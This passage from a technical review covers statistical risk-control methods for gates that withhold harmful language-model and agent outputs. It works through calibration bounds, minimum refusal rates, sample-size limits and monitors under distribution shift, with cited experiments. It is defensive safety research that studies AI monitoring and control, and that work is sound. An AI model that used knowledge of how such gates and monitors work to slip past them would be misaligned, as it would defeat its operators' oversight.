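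Bai and Ramdas illustrate the method with two types of case, high-loss (H) and low-loss (L). The operator chooses a caution level c between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 − c for an H case and (1 − c)/2 for an L case. There are n = 2 calibration cases and the budget α is 1/2, so (n + 1)α is 1.5.

Suppose both calibration cases are L. Envelope CRC adds the largest possible loss, 1 − c, to the two calibration losses:

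(1 − c)/2 + (1 − c)/2 + (1 − c) ≤ 1.5,

which gives c = 1/4. For one H and one L, the same calculation gives c = 2/5.

Now suppose the next case is H, so the full set is H, L, L:

- Leaving out H leaves two L cases, so c is 1/4 and the loss of H is 3/4.
- Leaving out either L leaves one H and one L, so c is 2/5 and the loss of L is 3/10.

The total is 0.75 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.35, which leaves 0.15 of the budget unused, or 0.05 per case. The loss of H may therefore rise from 0.75 to 0.80, which lowers c from 1/4 to 1/5. If the next case is L, the total is 3 × 3/8 = 1.125 and each case's share of the unused budget is 0.125, which would allow c to fall to 0. The new rule has to be safe in both situations, so it sets c to 1/5.

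The operator can then repeat the calculation from the new rule, and in this example c approaches 1/8. For convex losses, Bai and Ramdas prove that the repetitions converge to a rule that no other valid rule improves on, meaning that any valid rule that is less cautious on one calibration fold is more cautious on another. There can be several such rules, and another one here sets c to 1/10 for two L cases but is more cautious when there is one of each type.

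The recertification test used CIFAR-100 with 50 calibration images and a version of the system that gives more specific answers when the classifier is more confident. The results are averages over 300 random splits.

| Budget | Method | Mean loss | Mean number of classes in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | CRC | 1.22% | 55.1 |
| 2% | 500 rounds of recertification | 1.81% | 51.6 |
| 15% | CRC | 14.21% | 10.77 |
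| 15% | One round | 14.28% | 10.59 |
| 15% | 500 rounds | 14.95% | 8.92 |

With a 15% budget, the answers became 17% shorter and the mean loss rose almost to the budget. This is an improvement for an operator who wants specific answers and accepts a 15% loss. But recertification makes a system more useful only by allowing more loss, so an operator who wants less harm than the budget allows has no reason to use it. The possible gain also shrinks as the calibration fold grows. Under the conditions of the lower bound, the procedure leaves at most 3.9 percentage points unused with 50 calibration cases and at most 0.4 with 499.

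Computing time is modest in this experiment but can grow quickly. One round may need up to nK recalibrations, where K is the number of possible outcomes for the new case, although most of the computation is shared between them. For the 15% budget, CRC took 0.003 milliseconds per image, one round took 0.004 and 500 rounds took 138. When a rule depends on individual scores, the number of cases to track over many rounds grows exponentially with the number of calibration cases that have a loss. If there are only a few types of case, as in the H and L example, the operator can compute one table in advance and reuse it.

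Recertification also requires a known loss family, meaning the operator must be able to compute the loss of every possible new case at every setting. This is easy with 100 possible labels but much harder when the outcomes form a continuum, and checking a sample of them does not establish the guarantee.

The method gains nothing in the running example. With no ties and at least ten harmful cases, the leave-one-out total is exactly 10, so no budget is left. With the tied scores described above, the total is 7, and each case's share of the remaining 3 is 3/500. Passing a harmful response raises its loss from 0 to 1, far more than 3/500. The gate could use this share only by sending responses with the third score at random, with a probability of just 0.6% after one round.

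### The price of a high-probability guarantee

These gaps all concern a guarantee about the average over calibration folds. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) instead gives a high-probability guarantee for cases drawn independently from one distribution.

For each candidate threshold, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the true loss, with error probability δ. It then picks the most permissive threshold such that the bound is below α there and at every stricter candidate. Testing many thresholds does not raise the probability of an unsafe choice above δ. Let τ₀ be the strictest candidate whose true loss is above α. The loss never falls as the gate becomes more permissive, so the unsafe candidates are τ₀ and every more permissive one. The operator can pick one of these only if the bound at τ₀ is below α, which has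 probability at most δ.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that the loss be monotone. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the true loss is above α, using a p-value computed from the calibration losses. The operator rejects hypotheses with a procedure that limits the chance of even one false rejection to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold whose hypothesis is rejected has a true loss of at most α, so the operator may choose any of them, even by looking at the same data again.

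One such procedure, the Bonferroni correction, tests each of m candidates at level δ/m. Another, fixed-sequence testing, tests the candidates in an order chosen in advance, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. Fixed-sequence testing is usually much less wasteful when the operator knows which thresholds are likely to be safe. *Learn then Test* can also handle several losses at once, gates with more than one setting, and the rate of harm per response sent. For that rate, with δ = 10% and a budget of 2%, a threshold can pass only if the gate sends at least 114 calibration responses, even if none is harmful, because 0.98¹¹⁴ is just below 0.1.

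How much budget these methods leave unused depends on the confidence bound. In the running example, n is 499, α is 2% and δ is 10%.

The Hoeffding bound, the simplest version, uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average calibration loss. Here this margin is √(2.303/998), or 4.8 percentage points, which exceeds the budget, so no threshold passes even if it lets no harmful responses through. The operator would need 2,879 cases before such a threshold could pass.

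The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the estimated variance of the losses, which is small when harm is rare. The bound is 1.4% with no harmful responses, so the threshold passes, but one harmful response raises it to 2.09%, and the threshold fails.

**Clopper–Pearson.** For a 0-or-1 loss, the operator can use the exact binomial distribution. A threshold passes if k harmful responses or fewer would be unlikely at a true loss of 2%:

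P(Bin(499, 0.02) ≤ 5) = 6.6%

P(Bin(499, 0.02) ≤ 6) = 12.9%.

The limit is 10%, so the gate can let 5 harmful calibration responses through.

**Hoeffding–Bentkus** combines a tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality with an inequality based on the binomial distribution, and works for any loss between 0 and 1. It allows 4.

The next table compares the rules, assuming no ties and finely spaced thresholds. If a rule lets k harmful calibration responses through, its expected loss is (k + 1)/500, and the chance that its true loss is above 2% is P(Bin(499, 0.02) ≤ k). The Bonferroni row is for 102 candidate thresholds.

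| Rule | Harmful calibration responses allowed | Expected loss | Chance that the true loss is above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 9 | 2.0% | 46% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 4 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson with Bonferroni | 1 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| Hoeffding, simplest version | Gate stops everything | 0% | 0% |

On average, even the best high-probability rule leaves 40% of the budget unused. The guarantee itself requires most of this unused budget, but a poor bound can leave even more unused, as the lower rows show. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound whenever the loss is 0 or 1.

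For other losses they recommend a betting bound from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. To test whether the true loss could be as high as R, the operator imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each calibration case that its loss will be below R. If the true loss is R or more, the gambler's money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. When δ is 10%, reaching 10 units is therefore enough to rule out a true loss of R or more.

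The betting bound gets much tighter when losses vary little. If all 499 calibration cases had a loss of exactly 0.015, the betting bound would be just under 2%, compared with 2.9% for empirical Bernstein and 6.3% for the simplest Hoeffding bound. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) compared the three bounds on language-model outputs and found the same order at strict limits. Hoeffding certified 51 configurations, Bernstein 72 and betting 80.

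In the running example, though, the betting bound depends on the order of the cases. If the harmful responses that pass are spread evenly through the fold, the bound allows only 2. If none appear in the first 130 or so cases, the gambler reaches 10 units, and the threshold passes however many appear later. The guarantee still holds, but an operator could abuse this dependence by trying several orders, so the operator should fix the order in advance. Kotte's version uses the lowest result over 22 orders chosen beforehand.

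### When the stronger guarantee is worth it

With more calibration data, the procedure leaves less of the budget unused. With 4,999 requests, CRC would let 99 harmful responses through and Clopper–Pearson about 86, so the expected loss under Clopper–Pearson would be about 1.7%. Bates and colleagues suggest that, for a 1% budget, a few thousand cases are enough to bring the upper bound typically within 10% of the true loss. That seems too optimistic for a 0-or-1 loss. By the normal approximation, getting that close takes about 16,000 cases for a loss of 1% and 8,000 for a loss of 2%.

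Once an operator has accepted the stricter limit that a high-probability guarantee requires, more confidence tightens that limit only a little. In the running example, the allowed number of harmful responses is 5 at δ = 10%, 4 at 5% and 3 at 1%.

How many harmless responses each gate withholds depends on the scorer. If the scores are random, CRC withholds about 70% of harmless responses and Clopper–Pearson, which gives the stronger guarantee, withholds about 83%. If the scorer ranks every harmful response above every harmless one, both gates withhold only harmful responses.

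The case for leaving some of the budget unused is strongest when an operator calibrates once and then uses the threshold for a long time. Uddin and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, because a guarantee about the average allows frequent violations in individual deployments. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2026) makes the same point about a wider class of risk measures and proposes a high-probability method for them. In the running example, about 7% of operators who use CRC end up with a true loss above 3%, compared with about 0.3% of those who use the Clopper–Pearson threshold. For a service with a million requests a year, a loss that high means at least 10,000 more harmful responses than it budgeted for.

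Frequent recalibration gives an operator less reason to use the stronger, high-probability guarantee, which leaves more of the budget unused. Suppose the operator draws 499 fresh, independent requests every week and sets a new CRC threshold each time. Some weeks will be over budget and others under, but the average true loss over a year has a standard deviation of only about 0.09 percentage points around 2%. The stronger guarantee would cut the expected loss to 1.2%, but if the operator only cares about the yearly total, CRC already keeps that close to the budget. If a single bad week could do serious damage, each week's threshold needs its own high-probability guarantee.

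For a 0-or-1 loss, an operator can use CRC software to get the Clopper–Pearson guarantee by lowering the budget. CRC with a budget of 1.2% allows 5 harmful calibration responses, the same number Clopper–Pearson allows with a budget of 2%. If the cases are independent, the resulting threshold therefore guarantees an expected loss of at most 1.2% and gives at least 90% confidence that the true loss is at most 2%.

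## When the budget can be met only by refusing

An operator can also set a budget so strict that the gate meets it by withholding nearly everything. This can happen when the calibration fold is too small for the budget, when the model's responses cause so much harm that any gate would have to withhold a large share of them, or when the scorer can't pick out the harmful ones.

### Too few labelled cases

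CRC adds the worst-case loss B to the calibration losses before dividing by n + 1, so the corrected average is never below B/(n + 1). If the budget α is smaller than that, every threshold fails the test, including the one that stops everything, even if no calibration case was harmful. For a 0-or-1 loss, the operator therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled cases. The last column below is for a high-probability guarantee with δ = 10% and the exact binomial bound.

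| Budget | Cases before any threshold passes | Cases before nine harmful responses may pass | Cases for a high-probability guarantee, if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,999 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99,999 | 23,025 |

Having the minimum number of calibration cases makes it possible to pass the test, but the gate may still have to refuse almost every response. With 99 cases and a budget of 1%, it must stop every harmful response in the calibration fold, so one harmful response with a very low score is enough to force this.

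When the budget is below the limit, the operator can still stop everything. Aldirawi and colleagues use the safest setting when no threshold passes. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi could not test a 1% budget on their largest power network because of this limit.

The leave-one-out test of Bai and Ramdas shows that a more sophisticated deterministic rule would not help. For a 0-or-1 loss, the leave-one-out total of a valid rule is at most (n + 1)α, which is now below 1. Suppose that a rule, after some calibration fold, serves new requests with a score of 0.1. If a harmful request with that score is added to the fold, the rule serves it when it is the one left out, so the total is at least 1 and the rule is not valid. The same argument works for any score, so the only valid deterministic rule serves nothing. There are also too few data to support a better rule. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, 499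 requests produce no harmful responses about 61% of the time.

Refusing at random gets round the limit. With 49 labelled requests and a budget of 1%, the operator can calibrate a gate for 2% and toss a coin before each request to decide whether to use the gate or refuse. The expected loss is then at most 1%, but only because the service turns away half of its requests unseen. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) likewise points out that withholding answers at random lowers the rate of false answers without improving any decision.

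The requirement is harder to meet when only harmful or severe cases count towards n, as in Li and Yu's medical study. The numbers below are for a policy that makes no errors, and they include the correction for testing many policies at once.

| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for 2% | Needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 614 | 242 |
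| Skin | 344 | 1,015 | 505 | 199 |
| Retina | 65 | 918 | 457 | 180 |

No policy could have passed at 1% or 2% on any of these datasets. On the retinal images, the chosen policy made no errors on the 65 severe cases, but the upper limit was still 13.2%. For chest X-rays at 1%, testing one policy instead of the whole set would have cut the number of cases required from 1,233 to 459, but only 366 were available.

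### The smallest share a gate can withhold

An operator whose ungated loss μ is above the budget must withhold some cases, even with unlimited labels. Let w be the share withheld and M the largest loss any case can have. The withheld cases account for at most Mw of the ungated loss, so the served cases account for at least μ − Mw.

If the budget applies to the average loss among served cases, those cases contribute at most α(1 − w). Therefore

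μ ≤ α(1 − w) + Mw, which gives w ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

If the budget applies to the average over all cases, as in plain CRC, the served cases contribute at most α, so

μ ≤ α + Mw, which gives w ≥ (μ − α)/M.

Suppose a model gets 42 of 100 questions wrong and the budget is 10%. If the budget applies to all questions, the model must refuse at least 32% of them. Withholding 32 wrong answers leaves 10 wrong per 100 questions, although those 10 are 14.7% of the 68 answers that users receive. If the budget applies only to served answers, the minimum refusal rate is (0.42 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 35.6%. Withholding 35 wrong answers leaves 7 wrong among 65, or 10.8%, which exceeds the budget. Withholding 36 leaves 6 among 64, or 9.4%.

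When harm is rare, the two minimum refusal rates are almost equal. For the language-model service, with a harm rate of 6% and a budget of 2%, they are 4% and 4.1%.

A smaller M raises the minimum share of answers that must be withheld, because each refusal can remove less loss. If M were 0.5, with μ still at 42%, an operator would have to withhold at least 80% of answers to keep the average loss among served answers at 10%.

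Kotte proves the minimum share of cases that a gate must withhold to meet a budget on served cases, and shows when a gate can reach that minimum. Every withheld case must have the maximum loss M, so there must be enough cases with that loss and the score must identify them. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the mean loss μ is 50%, and the budget for served cases is 25%. The formula gives a minimum of 33%, but even a gate with a perfect score would have to withhold half the cases, because many have middling losses.

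These minimums apply to true losses, which the operator has to estimate. With 1,000 labelled cases and a budget of 10%, Kotte's correction for sampling error lowers the minimum by about 4.3 percentage points. In the example with 42 wrong answers, it falls from 35.6% to 31.3%. Under CRC, the minimum applies to the average share withheld over calibration folds, so a gate whose threshold is permissive by chance may withhold less.

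### When the score carries no information

A gate reaches the minimum only if its scorer ranks cases well. Suppose instead that harmful and harmless cases look the same to the gate, so that each has the same chance q of getting through. If a share p of all cases are harmful, the expected loss is pq. Keeping it within α requires q ≤ α/p, so the gate must stop harmless cases at a rate of at least

1 − α/p.

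Yu and colleagues prove this for pairs of agent runs, one harmful and one harmless, whose scores match up to and including the decisive action. The service with 6% harm must stop at least 67% of harmless responses to meet a budget of 2%, and at least 98.3% to meet a budget of 0.1%.

An uninformative score is even worse when the budget applies to served cases. Selecting cases by such a score leaves their expected loss at μ, so if μ is above the budget, the operator cannot serve any cases.

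Yu and colleagues constructed 80 pairs of episodes, each with one leak and one harmless message. With a budget of 10%, a gate that can't distinguish the two must stop at least 80% of the harmless messages. A gate that scored only the proposed message stopped all of them, because leaks and harmless messages had identical scores and no threshold could separate them. G-CARB, which could also trace where the data came from, stopped no harmless messages. Both gates stopped every leak.

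The most extreme result on AgentDojo was for Qwen3 at a budget of 2.5%, where the gate stopped every episode and the agent completed no tasks. Qwen3's ungated loss was 22.5%, so even a gate with useless scores could have met the budget by stopping 89% of harmless episodes. The gate probably stopped all of them because its scores were coarse. At a budget of 5%, the harm rate was 4.1%, so there seems to have been no usable threshold between the one used there and stopping every episode.

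At this budget, refusing episodes at random would have worked better than using the scorer. If the operator had refused each episode at the start with probability 8/9 and let the rest run without a gate, expected harm would have been 2.5%, and 11% of episodes would have run to the end.

### A test on six language models

Kotte measured how often a gate can meet strict budgets on ordinary language tasks. The study used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters: four versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 4B and Ministral 8B. The eight datasets cover four kinds of task: finding names of people, places and other entities in text (three datasets), answering factual questions (two), answering multiple-choice questions (two), and producing data in JSON, a structured format (one).

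The loss is 1 for a wrong answer on the question sets and one minus F1, a standard accuracy measure, on the extraction tasks. The comparison covered six confidence scores, including the probabilities the model gave its words and self-consistency (the share of ten sampled answers that match the main one). A configuration is one combination of model, dataset, score and budget, where the budget is 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%.

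For each of the 716 configurations, Kotte used 60% of the data for calibration and looked for a threshold with a high-probability guarantee (δ = 10%) on average loss among served answers. A configuration counts as certified if at least one threshold passes. Kotte certified 80 configurations with the betting bound, 72 with Bernstein and 51 with Hoeffding, almost all of them from one task.

| Task | Average loss without a gate | Least share withheld at a 10% budget | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
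|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 3% | 0% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Finding names | 46% | 40% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Factual questions | 62% | 58% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 42% | 36% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nine in ten certificates under the betting bound were for the task where most of the models hardly needed a gate. On the other three tasks, none of the bounds certified anything at a budget of 5% or 10%.

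The budgets may still have been within reach despite those failures. With a minimum refusal rate of 58% on factual questions, a system could still answer up to 42% of them. The scores were often weak. On the name-finding datasets, a score based on word probabilities ranked a better answer above a worse one only 51% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Self-consistency did so 65% to 72% of the time on those datasets and about 80% on factual questions.

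The search rule probably accounts for some failures too. It starts with the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration answers and stops at the first failure. With 20 answers, none of the three bounds can pass at a budget of 20% or less, even if every answer is right. A configuration could therefore pass at these budgets only if its first threshold accepted considerably more than 20 answers. Hoeffding certified no JSON configurations at a 5% budget because, with 360 calibration cases, its margin alone is about 6.5 percentage points.

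The certified thresholds rarely went over budget on test data, with no violations in the main split. Over five random splits, Hoeffding had 1 violation among 261 certificates, Bernstein had 1 among 361 and betting had 1 among 409, all from the same configuration. Although the splits overlap, these rates are far below the 10% that δ allows, which suggests that the bounds were stricter than necessary. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Kotte reports only as a side analysis, certified 94 configurations in the main split and had 6 violations among 479 certificates over the five splits.

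The order of the bounds changes at looser budgets. There are 179 combinations of model, dataset and score at each budget.

| Budget | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| 40% | 57 | 48 | 55 |

The Bernstein bound is tighter when losses vary little, but it has an extra term that the Hoeffding bound does not. At error rates near 25% or 30%, right-or-wrong losses vary almost as much as they can, so the advantage nearly disappears and the extra term remains. In one case, 21.6% of 222 accepted answers were wrong. The upper limit was 29.8% with Hoeffding and 31.6% with Bernstein, so only Hoeffding met a 30% budget. This reversal can occur at budgets as low as 16.9%, depending on the number of accepted answers.

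### Moving the gate to new data

Kotte also calibrated gates on one dataset and used them on another, with a budget of 10%. The transfers were from news articles to social media, from news to Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to Google searches. In 14 of the 16 transfers, the average loss among served answers was over budget. The gates in the other two served almost no answers.

The ungated loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so any gate would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of the answers to meet the budget. Many of the transferred gates withheld far too few. On social media, the smallest Qwen model's gate barely reduced the average loss, from 53% for all answers to 52% for those served.

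A method that adjusts its threshold after every case also went over budget in 14 transfers, at each of seven step sizes. When its threshold is free to move, it keeps the average loss over all cases near the budget, but that average counts refused cases as zero loss. If it answers a quarter of cases and the overall loss is 10%, the loss among the cases it answers is 40%.

Kotte's monitor had no violations on the same 16 transfers. For each candidate threshold, it tracks all past cases that would have passed, including cases it withheld, and computes an upper limit on their average expected loss. For a single threshold and n such cases, the limit is their average observed loss plus

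√((n/4 + 25)(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(1 + n/100))) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit is correct at every moment, however the data change. The monitor allows a threshold only if its limit is within budget.

The gate had no violations on the 16 transfers because it served essentially no answers there. It served more on easier data. With a 10% budget on the JSON task, it served 388 of 600 answers from a Qwen model that made no errors. It withheld the other 212, which is exactly the number of cases without a loss that the formula requires before the limit for a single threshold falls to 10%. With a 40% budget on news articles, it served 97% of answers from the same model, whose ungated loss was about 26%.

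Neither of those streams needed a gate. Ministral on social media was a harder case, with an ungated loss of 44% and a budget of 40%. The monitor stayed within budget but withheld 44% of answers, although the minimum needed was about 6%.

The monitor starts closed, serving no answers, so without labels on withheld cases it would never have the evidence needed to open. A version that learns only from served answers has to serve some before there is evidence that they are safe, and it went over budget in 14 of the 16 transfers.

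Kotte also proves that feedback on served cases is not enough to guarantee that their average loss stays within budget at every moment for arbitrary data. A gate must decide whether to serve a case before it learns the loss, so an adversary can give the first served case a loss of 1. The average loss among served cases is then 1, which exceeds any budget below 1. To stay within budget at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, the gate can therefore have at most a δ chance of ever serving a case.

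The proof is sound for that guarantee, but the same adversary would defeat a gate with full feedback, because labels on withheld cases cannot be used to tell that the next case will be harmful. Kotte's monitor avoids this problem only because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average expected loss of past cases that would have passed a threshold, not the observed loss of the cases it served. The practical benefit of full feedback is that the monitor can learn without testing cases on users.

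Full feedback is realistic when a program can check every output. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital assistant whose answers go through automatic checks of doses, drug conflicts and citations, with a 5% limit on failures among released answers. But if a check is fast enough to run before release, the hospital could simply withhold whatever fails it. The time their monitor takes to approve a threshold grows with the inverse square of the margin between the threshold's loss and the budget, so halving the margin requires about four times as many cases. Khosravi and Huo prove that no sequential test can improve on that rate.

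### What helps

The table gives the share of all responses that the language-model service must withhold, assuming unlimited labels and a budget over all requests.

| Situation | Random scores | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 6% harm, 2% budget | 67% | 4% |
| Better model: 3% harm, 2% budget | 33% | 1% |
| Looser budget: 6% harm, 4% budget | 33% | 2% |

With a better model, less has to be withheld to meet the budget. In Kotte's study, going from 3 to 72 billion parameters cut the ungated loss on news articles from 42% to 24% and the minimum share withheld at a 10% budget from 35.6% to 15.6%. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably require less withholding on these tasks.

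A better score moves the gate from the random column towards the perfect one, but never below the minimum. To be better, a new score has to contain information that the existing scores lack. Kotte combined the existing scores with a logistic regression, which improved the ranking slightly on average but certified no additional configurations.

More labels remove the sample-size limit and reduce the caution that a high-probability guarantee requires, but they do not change the shares in the table. A tighter bound reduces only that caution, so neither remedy can make a budget far below the ungated loss workable when the score is poor. Adjusting the threshold as cases arrive does not change the minimum either.

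A looser budget allows fewer refusals but more harm. An operator can set it by deciding how bad a refusal is compared with a harmful response. If a refusal is a tenth as bad, serving a case is worthwhile when that case's chance of harm is below 10%. Kotte uses this ratio as the limit on average loss among served cases, which is too generous because an average of 10% can include cases with a 30% chance of harm, which it would be better to refuse.

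Referring cases to a person shifts the work to them, and if the referral cost is set too low, the policy again refuses every case. Li and Yu added a referral option to their chest X-ray policy and counted referral as harmless. The average modelled loss fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, but at the lowest referral cost the policy referred every patient.

An operator who needs the service to answer a certain share of requests can make that a second requirement. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) test whether a threshold meets both an error limit among served answers and a minimum share served after the mix of requests has changed. If no threshold passes, the procedure reports that it cannot certify both requirements together. The number of labelled cases it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the required share and the best achievable share.

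Of 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified 583 when given the exact change in the mix and 8 when it had to estimate the change, with no violations in either case. It certified nothing when applied to a move from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles. A later analysis estimated that the largest share of questions the system could answer within the error limit was below the required minimum at every setting tested.
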